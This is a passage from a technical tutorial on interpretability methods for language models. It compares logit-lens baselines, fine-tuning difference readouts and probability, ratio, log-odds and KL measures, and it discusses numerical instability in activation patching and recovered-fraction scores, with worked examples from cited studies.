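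In the paper's example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answers a question about the capital of Vietnam. For the token "capital", layer 12 gets a credit of 0.959 and layer 14 gets −0.081, so the token's probability fell at layer 14 before recovering. The city's name is two tokens, "H" and "anoi". The largest credit for "H" is 0.704, at layer 15, and the largest for "anoi" is 0.59, at layer 16.

Layer 12's credit of 0.959 covers everything from the starting point up to that layer, because layer 12 is the lowest one in the example and the credits from layers 12 to 16 account for the whole change. It doesn't mean that layer 12 itself produced the word "capital". Adding layer 6 to the selection could take away some or most of that credit. *IG-Lens* acknowledges that the credits depend on the chosen layers and that the method ignores what a layer contributes through later layers, for example when attention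 copies information from one position to another.

Previous-layer differences also inherit the bias of the lens. If the logit lens assigns too little probability to a word until the last few layers, those layers get credit for the correction even if much earlier layers had already determined the word. *IG-Lens* proposes testing for such errors by disabling or replacing individual layers and checking whether the probability drops most for the layers with the most credit. This test has not yet been run, so although the credits exactly account for how the readout changes, there is no evidence that they identify the layers on which the prediction depends.

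### The same model before fine-tuning

The baselines so far all come from a single model. The original model is a natural baseline for measuring the effects of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Both models process the same text, and the researcher compares their probabilities at the same position and layer. This largely cancels the effects of word frequency, sentence content and the layer's typical behaviour.

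Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use this baseline in a method they call the Activation Difference Lens. They subtract hidden states first and read out the result:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the original hidden state from the fine-tuned one for each of the first five tokens.
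3. Average the differences over all texts, separately for each position.
4. Read the five average vectors with the logit lens and with Patchscopes.

Averaging over texts removes what is specific to each text and leaves what fine-tuning added to all of them. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the most probable tokens in the Patchscopes readout included "stocks" (first), "options" (third) and "investments" (fourth), although the texts had nothing to do with finance.

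Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models of this kind. A second language model, which knew the purpose of the fine-tuning, judged how many of the 20 most probable tokens were relevant. At the best of the five positions, 20% to 80% of the tokens were judged relevant. Taking the best position raises the figure, and an automatic judge can be too generous. Minder and colleagues excluded one set of models from the comparison because coding tokens in those models' readouts inflated the scores.

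In a stronger test, another language model had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning from the readouts and from text generated by adding the difference vectors to the model being studied. It identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases after asking the two models at most five questions. Without the difference vectors, it succeeded in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

Applying the logit lens to the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' hidden states shows the direction in which fine-tuning moved them, but not how far. The lens rescales every vector to a standard size, so a small difference and a large one in the same direction produce the same distribution. For Patchscopes, the experimenters multiply the difference by a factor that another language model selects, so the probabilities also depend on that factor. To measure the size of a change, the researcher can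 read each model separately and compare a candidate's probabilities, using the original model's probability as p0 at every layer.

The method also works best on narrow training. Ordinary chat tuning, which uses varied data, left little or no readable trace. When Minder and colleagues mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated text, the language model could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may therefore have changed a model even when the average difference gives no meaningful tokens, since changes that depend on the text can cancel in the average.

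Fine-tuning can also change the coordinates of the hidden states. Minder and colleagues suspect this happened in Gemma 3 1B, where replacing part of the fine-tuned model's hidden state with that of the original model disrupted the model even along unrelated directions. The two models' hidden states are then no longer directly comparable, because their difference reflects the change of coordinates as well as any new content.

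The researcher must also decide which earlier version of the model to use as the baseline. Many models are chat-tuned before they are fine-tuned further. Subtracting the chat model isolates the effects of the last stage of training, while subtracting the base model leaves the effects of both stages in the difference. In a test on ten fine-tuned models, the narrow training was still identifiable after subtracting the base model, but its trace was weaker.

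## Difference, ratio or log-odds: measuring the shift

After choosing a baseline, the researcher has two probabilities for each candidate at each layer, p from the readout and p0 from the baseline, and has to decide how to compare them.

### The measures and their limits

For a single token:

- difference = p − p0
- ratio = p / p0
- log ratio = log(p / p0) = log p − log p0
- log-odds shift = log[p / (1 − p)] − log[p0 / (1 − p0)]

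For two candidates a and b with logits z_a and z_b:

- logit difference: L = z_a − z_b = log(p_a / p_b)
- log-odds shift between a and b = L − L0, where L0 is the same quantity for the baseline

For the whole readout:

- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence = Σ p(t) · log[p(t) / p0(t)], summed over all tokens t

The logarithms here are natural ones, and their unit is the nat. One nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72.

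| Measure | Question it answers | Range | Stays the same if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | How much probability did the token gain? | −p0 to 1 − p0 | other tokens trade probability among themselves |
| Ratio | By what factor did its probability change? | 0 to 1/p0 | p and p0 both change by the same factor |
| Log ratio | The same, with gains and losses on one scale | −∞ to −log p0 | p and p0 both change by the same factor |
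| Log-odds shift | How far did the token move against all others combined? | −∞ to ∞ | other tokens trade probability among themselves |
| Logit difference | Which of two candidates is ahead, and by how much? | −∞ to ∞ | both candidates change by the same factor |
| Log-odds shift between two candidates | How far did the balance between them move? | −∞ to ∞ | both candidates change by the same factor |
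| KL divergence | How much did the whole readout change? | 0 to ∞ | the tokens swap labels |

A plain ratio treats gains and losses unequally. The score in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* is the baseline probability divided by the new probability, minus 1. It is 5 for a fall from 0.6 to 0.1 but −0.83 for a rise from 0.1 to 0.6. The paper reports the score on a logarithmic scale because the score grows without bound as the answer's probability falls. The natural log of the new probability divided by the baseline is −1.79 for the fall and +1.79 for the rise, so both changes have the same size.

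If p0 is the token's average probability over many contexts, as with the layer average, the log ratio is also called pointwise mutual information. It is zero when the token's probability in a context equals its average. Over the contexts that went into the average, the differences have a mean of 0 and the ratios a mean of 1, but the log ratios have a mean of 0 or less. For example, if a word has a probability of 0.01 in one context and 0.0001 in another, the average is 0.00505, the log ratios are 0.68 and −3.92, and their mean is −1.62. A negative mean log ratio over unrelated sentences is therefore normal and doesn't show that the model suppresses the word.

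The log-odds shift has a property that the difference and the ratio lack. Let R be the sum of exp(z_j) over all the other tokens. Then:

p / (1 − p) = exp(z) / R, so log[p / (1 − p)] = z − log R

If something adds 2 to the token's logit and leaves the other logits unchanged, the log-odds rise by exactly 2, whatever the token's probability was before.

The log-odds shift between two candidates equals the difference between their log ratios. Gong and colleagues multiply this shift when they recalibrate a readout.

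### Why a single logit is not enough

Logits are fixed only up to a constant that has no effect on the probabilities, and this constant can differ from layer to layer. The formula for the log-probability shows how it enters:

z(t) = log p(t) + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the last term is 20 at layer 15 of the "bank" example and 17 at layer 25. The logits are then:

| | Layer 15 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
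| " shore": probability | 0.006 | 0.030 |
| " shore": logit | 14.9 | 13.5 |
| " finance": probability | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| " finance": logit | 16.1 | 12.8 |
| Logit difference | −1.2 | 0.7 |

The logit of " shore" falls by 1.4 while its probability rises fivefold, so a plot of that logit across layers would misleadingly suggest that the river meaning fades. The difference between the logits of " shore" and " finance" correctly shows " shore" overtaking " finance", because the constant appears in both logits and cancels.

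Some software sets the mean logit of every readout to zero, which removes the constant. Each resulting value is in effect also a logit difference, between a token and the average token, so it can change because the logits of thousands of irrelevant tokens changed.

A logit difference still depends on how sharp the readout is. Doubling every logit doubles the difference, so a value of 2 at one layer and 4 at another may reflect only a sharper readout, with no change in content. Sharpening doesn't change the sign of the difference, which shows which candidate is ahead.

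### Layer 15, measured several ways

| Measure at layer 15 | " shore" | " finance" | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.006 | 0.020 | " finance" |
| Difference | 0.0058 | 0.010 | " finance" |
| Ratio | 30 | 2 | " shore" |
| Log ratio | 3.40 | 0.69 | " shore" |
| Log-odds shift | 3.41 | 0.70 | " shore" |

The logit difference between " shore" and " finance" is log(0.0002 / 0.010) = −3.91 in the baseline and log(0.006 / 0.020) = −1.20 in the readout. This is a shift of 2.71 nats towards " shore", though the readout still gives " finance" the higher probability.

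These results are compatible because " finance" started with fifty times the probability of " shore". Multiplying by 2 adds more to a large number than multiplying by 30 adds to a very small one. The log-odds combine the starting point and the change in the same way that Bayes' rule combines prior odds and evidence:

(0.0002 / 0.010) × (30 / 2) = 0.02 × 15 = 0.3

The odds for " shore" against " finance" were 1 to 50. The river sentence multiplied them by 15, to about 1 to 3.3. That is a large shift, but " shore" would have needed a factor of more than 50 to become more likely than " finance".

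The raw probabilities show that a token drawn from this readout is more likely to be " finance" than " shore". The differences show that " finance" also gained more probability, while the ratios show that " shore" rose by a much larger factor over its baseline. The 2.71 nats are the most direct evidence of whether the river sentence pushed the readout towards one meaning of "bank". None of these numbers supports the claim that the model has settled on the riverbank meaning at layer 15, though readers are most likely to draw that conclusion from the ratio of 30.

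The choice of measure also affects where " shore" appears to rise most. Its probability rises by 0.0056 between layers 5 and 15 and by 0.024 between layers 15 and 25, so a plot of differences shows most of the rise in the later interval. On a log scale, the same two rises are 2.71 and 1.61 nats, so the earlier interval has the larger one. With a fixed baseline, however, the choice of measure can't change which layer has the peak.

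### Equal pushes at different starting points

A token that goes from 0.90 to 0.99 and one that goes from 0.001 to 0.01 look very different on two of the measures and almost the same on the third:

| | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| Ratio | 1.1 | 10 |
| Log-odds shift | 2.40 | 2.31 |

Suppose one token's probability rises from 0.90 to 0.99 and another's rises from 0.001 to 0.01. The first change is ten times the second when measured by difference, but the second is about nine times the first when measured by ratio. The log-odds shifts are nearly equal because the probability of everything else fell tenfold in the first case, from 0.10 to 0.01, and the token's own probability rose tenfold in the second.

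The ratio understates the first change because it can never exceed 1/p0. A word with a baseline of 0.5 can at most double. In the "bank" example, the limit is 100 for " finance" and 5,000 for " shore". The top of a ranking by ratio will therefore be mostly words that were rare to begin with.

The log ratio and the log-odds shift are almost equal when a token's probability stays low (3.40 and 3.41 for " shore"), because 1 − p barely changes. They differ more once the token has a substantial share of the readout's probability. From a negligible baseline, the gap is about 0.1 nats when p reaches 0.1 and 0.7 nats when p reaches 0.5.

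The choice of scale also matters in real data. Rana compared the probability of a word with and without an instruction not to use it, in prompts where the model strongly tended towards the word. Where the model obeyed, the instruction lowered the average final probability from 0.93 to 0.22. Where it failed to obey, the probability fell only from 0.94 to 0.86. Measured by difference, the instruction had about nine times as much effect in the first group (0.71 against 0.08). The log-odds shifts computed from these averages are −3.85 and −0.94, so on that scale it had about four times as much effect. The instruction clearly did less in the failed cases, but the difference in probability understates how much it did.

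Rana also found that the curves for all conditions lay near zero in layers 0 to 21 and separated in layers 22 to 27, and inferred that the instruction takes effect in those last layers. But 0.00001 and 0.001 both look like zero on a plot that runs from 0 to 1. A hundredfold difference between conditions at layer 15 would be invisible, so the plotted raw probabilities don't rule out an earlier effect.

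Which scale to use depends on the purpose. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 matters little for predicting what the model will write, since the model will still almost never produce the word. But for measuring how strongly a hidden state pushes towards a word, the two changes in the table should count as about equal.

### What activation patching shows about the choice

Experiments with activation patching provide most of the evidence on how much the measure matters in practice. The method replaces one of a model's internal values with the value from another run:

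1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its internal values.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. Repeat the corrupted run with one internal value replaced by the saved one.

If "Paris" is more likely in the third run than in the corrupted run, which is the baseline, the replaced value carried information about the answer. Unlike Patchscopes, the method keeps the value at its original place in a nearly identical prompt.

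Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, scored the same replacements with different measures. For a test of factual recall, they used 145 pairs of prompts and GPT-2 XL. They restored the outputs of the multilayer perceptrons in five neighbouring layers at a time, at each position in the prompt. Then they added up the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last token of the subject by the total for the tokens in its middle:

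| How they corrupted the prompt | Change in probability | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped in another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added random noise to the subject's vectors | 1.74 | 0.77 |

According to an earlier hypothesis, models retrieve facts about a subject mainly at its last token. Results measured by the change in probability support this hypothesis under both corruptions, but results measured by the change in logit difference support it only weakly under the first corruption and give more weight to the middle tokens under the second.

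Scale may again explain part of this gap. Suppose the right answer has log-odds of −4 in the corrupted run, a probability of 0.018. A replacement that adds 2 nats raises the probability to 0.12, and one that adds 4 nats raises it to 0.50. The second replacement's effect is twice as large in nats but nearly five times as large in probability. Zhang and Nanda didn't test this explanation. They also didn't treat the hypothesis about the last token as established, so we can tell from their figures that the measures disagree but not which one is right.

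Zhang and Nanda's second test comes closer to having a known answer. After "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had identified which attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, affect this prediction. Two of them are negative heads, which work against the right name. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", restored one head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean.

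The logit difference detected both negative heads, but probability missed one. In the corrupted run, "Mary" had an average probability of only 0.03. Since a probability can't fall below zero, the largest possible negative effect was −0.03. The detection threshold was −0.027, so a head had to push "Mary" below 0.003 to be detected. The missed head scored −0.022. Corrupting the prompt with noise instead left "Mary" with a probability of 0.13, which could fall further, and probability then detected both heads.

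Zhang and Nanda then replaced all the names with unrelated ones, which lowered the probability of "Mary" to 0.0005. They could no longer detect either negative head using probability, but they could still detect both using the logit difference. Any difference in probability from a small baseline has the same limitation, because a probability can't fall below zero. At layer 15, the probability of " shore" can fall by at most 0.0002, so a researcher who plots p − p0 will never see a hidden state that strongly suppresses the river meaning. The log ratio and the log-odds have no lower limit.

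On two further tasks, with swapped tokens as the corruption, probability again detected fewer heads than the logit difference. It detected three heads against five on the greater-than task that Hanna and colleagues had studied, and two combinations of head and position against seven in a small model that completes Python documentation. Detecting more isn't necessarily better, though, because some of the additional detections may be false.

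### The case for the logit difference

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend computing several measures and trusting the logit difference most when the measures disagree. Their advice comes from experience with the method, and it isn't independent support for the first paper because Nanda co-wrote both.

Their main reason is that a transformer works by addition. Each component adds a vector to the hidden state, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of that state. Under the logit lens it is:

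L = (w_a − w_b) · norm(h)

where w_a and w_b are the two candidates' rows in the output matrix. Apart from the normalisation, every component's contribution is a fixed amount that doesn't depend on what the others do. A head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 changes the logit difference by 1 in every prompt. Its effect on the probability depends on where the probability stood before. Adding 2 to a token's logit takes it from 0.5 to 0.88, or from 0.002 to 0.015.

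This argument applies to lenses more directly than to Patchscopes. In Patchscopes, the inserted hidden state passes through the remaining layers, which are far from linear. The logit difference is still well defined, but the contributions of separate components probably won't add up.

Heimersheim and Nanda also value the logit difference because it ignores components that make every name more likely. In the John and Mary task, such components raise the probability of "Mary" without favoring it over "John", so their effect cancels in the difference.

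A single token's log-probability lacks this control, and it also flattens out once the token is the most likely one. In their example, GPT-2 medium completes "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The probability of the answer rises sharply at about layer 17, although the logit difference rises only modestly there. After that layer, the log-probability can hardly increase because it is close to its maximum of zero.

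### What the logit difference misses

The cancellation that removes irrelevant components can also hide the effect of interest. Suppose a hidden state raises the probability of " shore" from 0.0002 to 0.002 and of " finance" from 0.010 to 0.10. Both words become ten times as likely, which suggests that the state carries something about banks in general. But the log-odds between them stay the same, so a researcher using them to test whether the state conveys the word "bank" at all, in either sense, would find nothing.

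The logit difference between two tokens also doesn't show changes in a third token's score. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) studied how models pick the letter of the correct option in multiple-choice questions. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, two of the three models at first gave high scores to A, B, C or D, which weren't among the options, and switched to the listed letters only in later layers. The logit difference between Q and Z doesn't show this. Wiegreffe and colleagues saw it because they also tracked the highest score among all other tokens.

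Damaging the model can also improve the logit difference. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, so a replacement that merely disrupts the model and flattens its output will reduce the wrong answer's lead. The same could happen in the "bank" example. If an inserted vector were pure noise and produced a perfectly flat readout, " shore" and " finance" would be equally likely and L would be 0, a shift of 3.91 nats towards " shore", compared with 2.71 at layer 15.

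Checking the individual probabilities would reveal the error. In a flat readout over GPT-2's vocabulary, " shore" has a probability of 0.00002, a tenth of its baseline, whereas at layer 15 its probability is thirty times the baseline. Ranks are a second check. Dividing every baseline logit by 3.25 would also produce a shift of 2.71 nats, but it would leave all the ranks unchanged, and " shore" rose from 900th to 24th. A report of the log-odds shift should therefore include both candidates' own log ratios, which show whether " shore" rose or " finance" fell.

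### KL divergence: change without direction

KL divergence doesn't require choosing candidate tokens in advance. It averages the log ratios of all tokens, weighted by their probability in the readout, so it can detect changes nobody thought to look for. But it doesn't show which tokens changed or in what direction.

Common tokens also tend to dominate the divergence. Suppose the comma, which has a probability of 0.20 at layer 15, had a baseline of 0.10. It would then contribute 0.20 × log 2 = 0.139 nats, compared with 0.020 for " shore" and 0.014 for " finance". If the remaining tokens all fell by the same factor, they would together contribute −0.108 nats, giving a divergence of 0.065 nats. If the comma's baseline had also been 0.20, the divergence would be 0.019 nats, so most of the measured change comes from the comma.

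The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. For " shore" against all other tokens combined, it is 0.0146 nats with the readout first, as in the formula above, and 0.0051 with the baseline first. Belrose and colleagues put the model's final output first when they measured the bias of a lens, and Zhang and Nanda put the clean run first. Divergences from papers that use different orders aren't comparable.

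In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, KL divergence usually found more components than probability did, but it still missed some negative heads. When they changed the second "John", it detected both negative heads. When they replaced the first "John" and the first "Mary" with unrelated names, only the logit difference detected them. On the greater-than task, however, KL divergence detected a negative head that the logit difference missed. Heimersheim and Nanda consider KL divergence a good choice when the whole output is of interest, though it also registers variation that may be irrelevant.

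### Current practice

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly uses the logit difference when there is one right and one wrong token. The textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as often more informative than the probability of one token. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists it alongside KL divergence as a way to test whether a small set of components reproduces a model's behaviour. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a study of how models learn addition in which every answer is off by one, scores each attention head by a rescaled change in logit difference. These papers show that the measure has become customary, but they don't add evidence that it is better.

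*Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (2025) applies the idea to hidden layers. It subtracts the log-probability of an incorrect answer from that of the correct one at every layer, then computes the area of the curve above zero and the area below it. The first area is large if the readout favours the correct answer strongly or over many layers. The size of this difference depends on how peaked the readout is, so layers with peaked readouts count for more in these areas. Counting the layers on each side of zero would avoid this, but it would give a narrow lead the same weight as a wide one.

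When many tokens are correct, researchers often prefer probabilities, which they can add up. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, subtract the total probability of plural verbs from that of singular verbs to test whether a model matches the verb to its subject. They had numerical trouble with KL divergence, which becomes infinite if a probability in the second distribution rounds to zero. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, choose between the logit difference and the probability difference for each of twelve tasks.

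Wu and colleagues also describe a version of the logit difference for sets, which adds up the logits of all singular verbs and subtracts the logits of all plural ones. This works only if the two sets are the same size, because otherwise the arbitrary constant doesn't cancel. Zhang and Nanda used this measure for the greater-than task, where a start year of 1732 has 67 later endings and 32 earlier ones, so adding 1 to every logit would raise the score by 35. Setting the mean logit to zero beforehand fixes the constant. A cleaner solution is to add up the probabilities within each set and take the logarithm of the ratio of the two sums.

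*Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of why models make mistakes with closing brackets, has a similar weakness. One of its scores divides the logit of the correct token by the largest logit in the readout. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the second token is correct, the score is 0.5. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the score to 0.86. Subtracting the largest logit instead of dividing by it would avoid this, because the added constant would cancel.

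Some studies report both logits and probabilities. Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that logits show when a component pushes a token below the average, which is hard to see in probabilities because average and strongly suppressed tokens both have probabilities near zero. Log-probabilities would also show this. Wiegreffe and colleagues value probabilities for relating a candidate to the rest of the vocabulary and for allowing comparisons between models whose logits have different scales.

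Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, give each measure its own job. Their models had to count how often a letter occurs in a word, and accuracy was close to chance. For patching, they used the logit of the correct count minus the average logit of the two most probable wrong tokens, from which the constant cancels. To measure how the model loses the right answer, they followed a probability gap across layers with the logit lens:

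gap = P(the answer the model gave) − P(the correct answer)

The gap between the probabilities of the wrong and correct counts widened in the last layers, and Datta and colleagues conclude that components there suppress the correct count. The gap alone is weak evidence for this. They averaged it over cases in which the model answered wrongly, so it had to be positive at the end. If both probabilities are near zero in earlier layers, as in Rana's curves, the gap also has to appear late. Suppose the probability of the wrong count rises from 0.01 to 0.40 and that of the correct count from 0.01 to 0.30. The gap grows from 0 to 0.10 even though the correct count became thirty times as likely.

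Their patching results are better support, because restoring one attention head in the final layer of Qwen2.5-3B made the logit difference worse. This doesn't show whether the head lowers the correct count's logit or raises those of its competitors. Plotting the correct count's own log-probability across the last layers would help show which.

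## Small denominators and rounding: why scores become unstable

The ratio of 30 for " shore" at layer 15 comes from dividing by a baseline probability of only 0.0002. If a slightly different baseline prompt gave 0.0001, the ratio would double to 60, even though the model would almost never write " shore" after either prompt. Researchers call this numerical instability, but they also use the term when a score changes because the prompt or layer changed, or because the computer rounded its numbers.

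| Problem | How to test for it | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny baseline | Change p0 by a trivial amount | The ratio changes a lot, but the difference from the baseline hardly changes |
| Sensitivity to prompt or layer | Reword the prompt or read a neighbouring layer | The probabilities themselves change, but the same input always gives the same values |
| Floating-point error | Rerun the same input in another number format or batch size | Values change slightly, and some tokens tie exactly or have a probability of exactly zero |

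A researcher can reduce the problems caused by small denominators and rounding by computing the score differently. Sensitivity to the prompt or layer isn't a calculation error, so she can only measure it, by repeating the readout with other prompts and layers. In Huginn-3.5B, for example, the rank of the final predicted token rose and fell in a cycle of four blocks, and more decimal places would not have removed the swings.

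### Dividing by a tiny baseline

Halving the baseline of " shore" at layer 15 affects the measures very differently:

| Measure | p0 = 0.0002 | p0 = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.0058 | 0.0059 |
| Ratio | 30 | 60 |
| Log ratio | 3.40 | 4.09 |

Random errors in p0 also make ratios too large on average. Suppose the true baseline is 0.0002, but a measurement is equally likely to give 0.0001 or 0.0003. The ratio is then 60 or 20, with a mean of 40 instead of the true 30. The same error of 0.0001 in the baseline of " finance" (0.010) changes its ratio of 2 by only about 0.02. If the researcher ranks the whole vocabulary by ratio, the top of the list will therefore contain many rare words whose baselines were measured too low by chance.

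Taking logarithms reduces the influence of one bad baseline on an average, because halving p0 always adds 0.69 to the log ratio. In the example with 60 and 20, averaging on a log scale gives a ratio of about 35. But the log ratio still grows without limit as p0 approaches zero, and it is no more certain than the ratio it came from.

Another remedy is to set a minimum baseline m and replace every p0 below m with m. With m = 0.001, " shore" scores 6 and " finance" still scores 2. With m = 0.01, " shore" scores 0.6, which looks like a fall below the baseline although its probability rose thirtyfold. Applying the minimum to p as well avoids this error and gives " shore" a score of 1, meaning no measurable change. The researcher could instead exclude all tokens with a baseline below m, but this would remove the rare words that ratios are best for detecting.

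More baseline prompts make p0 more accurate. Suppose five prompts give " shore" probabilities of 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0002 and 0.0004. Their mean is 0.0002, with a standard error of about 0.000055. The ratio is 30 at that mean, but moving the mean one standard error either way gives ratios from 24 to 41. With twenty prompts and the same spread, the range would narrow to between 26 and 35. She should average the baselines before dividing, because averaging the five separate ratios (60, 60, 30, 30 and 15) gives 39 instead of 30.

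### Smoothing

Smoothing adds a small constant e to both probabilities:

smoothed ratio = (p + e) / (p0 + e)

This prevents division by zero and makes the score less sensitive to errors in p0. It can also change which token scores higher:

| e | " shore" | " finance" | " shore" if p0 were half as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| 0.001 | 5.83 | 1.91 | 6.36 |
| 0.01 | 1.57 | 1.50 | 1.58 |
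| 0.1 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.06 |

Writing the formula differently explains the change of order:

(p + e) / (p0 + e) = 1 + (p − p0) / (p0 + e)

When e is tiny, the divisor is almost equal to p0, so the score is close to the ordinary ratio. When e is much larger than both baselines, the divisor is almost the same for every token, so the scores rank tokens by their difference from the baseline. As e increases, the order of " shore" and " finance" reverses at about 0.013.

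The researcher should choose e before looking at the scores and report it, because a smoothed ratio can't be interpreted without it. The uncertainty in p0 is a sensible starting point. Here it is about 0.00005, which gives ratios of 24 for " shore" and 2.0 for " finance". Making e ten times smaller changes the ratio for " shore" to 29, and making it ten times larger changes it to 9, while " finance" stays close to 2. " shore" therefore ranks above " finance" throughout this range, but the size of its ratio depends on e. For a candidate set, she should add e once, after summing the probabilities, because adding it to each token would smooth larger sets more.

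The logit lens on GPT-2 already contains a smoothed division. The final normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's components and divides by √(v + 0.00001), where v is their variance. The constant makes no practical difference for an ordinary hidden state. For a very short vector, the constant is much larger than v, so the normalised components are close to zero and the lens returns nearly the same output as for a zero vector.

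In *Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) found such readouts when they applied the logit lens to gradients, vectors that show how a training step would change a model's weights. They computed gradients for changing GPT-2 medium's answer to "Lionel Messi plays for" from "Barcelona" to "Paris". At one layer, the lens ranked "Paris" first for the longest vector, which had a length of 1.2. For the shortest, with a length of 0.001, the top three tokens were a comma, "the" and "and", the same as for a vector of zeros.

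The size of the constant fits this result. GPT-2 medium's vectors have 1,024 components, so normalisation brings a vector of length 1.2 almost to the standard size, but one of length 0.001 to only 1% of it. The same could happen when a researcher reads out the difference between two hidden states, as Minder and colleagues did for fine-tuned models. A list of common words may mean only that the difference was small. Katz and colleagues found that lengthening the gradients before applying the lens made the target word more prominent. But lengthening amplifies noise by the same factor, so researchers who do this should report the original length next to the readout.

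### The recovered fraction

Activation patching has two reference runs, the clean one and the corrupted one, and researchers often rescale the patched score so that it falls between them:

recovered fraction = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The score is usually a logit difference. A fraction of 0 means that restoring the value had no effect, and 1 means that it restored the clean result completely. The fraction becomes unreliable when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ, as in the first of these two invented prompts:

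| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched score | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Corrupted score | 3.3 | −3.5 | −0.2 |
| Clean score | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Patched − corrupted | 0.3 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Clean − corrupted | 0.2 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Recovered fraction | 150% | 50% | 53% |

In prompt A, the corruption hardly changed the score, so an error of 0.1 in the patched score would move the fraction recovered by 50 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in prompt B. Yet both prompts count equally in the mean of the fractions. That mean is 100%, so a reader would conclude that the patch restores the clean result completely. Dividing the total recovery by the total gap between clean and corrupted scores gives 53%. This method weights each prompt by its gap, so prompt B gets 97% of the weight.

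*A Implies B* (2024) uses this ratio of means in a study of simple logic problems. Each prompt contains rules such as "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", three facts, and a question about C or E. Changing the question changes the correct answer. The experimenters ran Mistral and Gemma models on the original prompts, replaced one attention head's output with its output from the prompt with the changed question, and measured the logit difference between the two answers. They averaged this difference over the prompts, usually 60, before computing the ratio. A ratio near 1 means that replacing the head's output was enough to switch the model to the other answer.

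The ratio of means can still fail if the gaps have opposite signs. Suppose a third prompt has a clean score of −3.5 and a corrupted score of 3.5, because the model gets both versions wrong. Its gap of −7 cancels prompt B's gap, and the total shrinks from 7.2 to 0.2. The researcher can prevent this by keeping only prompts on which the model answers both versions correctly, or by setting a minimum gap in advance. She should also report how many prompts she excluded.

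### An unclipped fraction in a chart-reading study

Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, show how much protection such a selection gives. They tested two models that answer questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, on reading the exact value of one bar in a synthetic bar chart. For each chart, they made a second version that differed in one respect, such as the height of the bar. They then ran the model on the second version, restored some of the internal values from the original chart, and computed the recovered fraction.

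Niu and colleagues' score was the log-probability of the original chart's answer minus that of the second chart's answer. They summed log-probabilities over all tokens of each answer, so it didn't matter whether two numbers began with the same token. They did not clip the fraction to the range from 0 to 1. A value above 1 means the patch pushed the model beyond its original preference, and a value below 0 means it pushed the model further towards the second chart's answer.

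It is better not to clip the fraction. If a patch has no real effect, random errors will produce values on both sides of 0. Setting the negative values to 0 would make the average positive, which would look like a small recovery. Clipping would also have turned prompt A's 150% into a plausible 100%.

Niu and colleagues also checked that no gap between the clean and corrupted scores was smaller than one millionth. This rules out division by zero but still allows gaps like prompt A's 0.2, which is 200,000 times that limit. Their selection of charts was a much stronger safeguard. They kept only pairs of charts that had different correct answers and that both models had answered correctly. A model that answers both charts correctly will normally favour one answer on the first and the other on the second, so the two scores have opposite signs. Prompt A would have been excluded because its scores,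 3.3 and 3.5, are both positive.

This selection also limits what the results cover. When the experimenters changed the height of the bar, 91% of pairs qualified, but only 63% did when they changed the scale of the axis. The results for axis scales therefore cover the charts that were easier for the models.

Restoring the image regions around the changed top of the bar recovered 78% of the gap in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while restoring the unchanged body recovered 33%. For each question, Niu and colleagues also divided the fraction recovered by restoring the top by the fraction recovered by restoring the whole bar. They report both the mean of these ratios (0.857) and the median (0.944) so that a few unusual ratios don't dominate the summary. The mean is lower because a minority of questions had low ratios.

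With a coarser selection of image regions, the mean of the ratios was 0.960. Dividing the average fractions, 0.912 by 0.950, also gives 0.960. When the mean of the ratios and the ratio of the means agree this closely, small denominators are unlikely to have distorted the result. Any study that reports average ratios could include this comparison, which takes one line of code.

Niu and colleagues' curves across layers need more care. To measure how quickly an effect fades with depth, they divide the fraction at each layer by its value at layer 0, and they exclude a question only if that value is zero at numerical precision. A question whose fraction rises from 0.02 at layer 0 to 0.04 at layer 5 would therefore score 200% at layer 5. They also recommend reporting the original curve, since a weak effect can last through many layers and a strong one can vanish early.

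### When the denominator is the result

The patch effect in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* has a different small denominator. The experimenters had a model solve a school maths problem step by step and saved its hidden states. They then inserted these one at a time into a second run, in which the model had to answer at once. The patch effect is the drop in the probability of the second run's original answer, divided by that answer's probability after the insertion.

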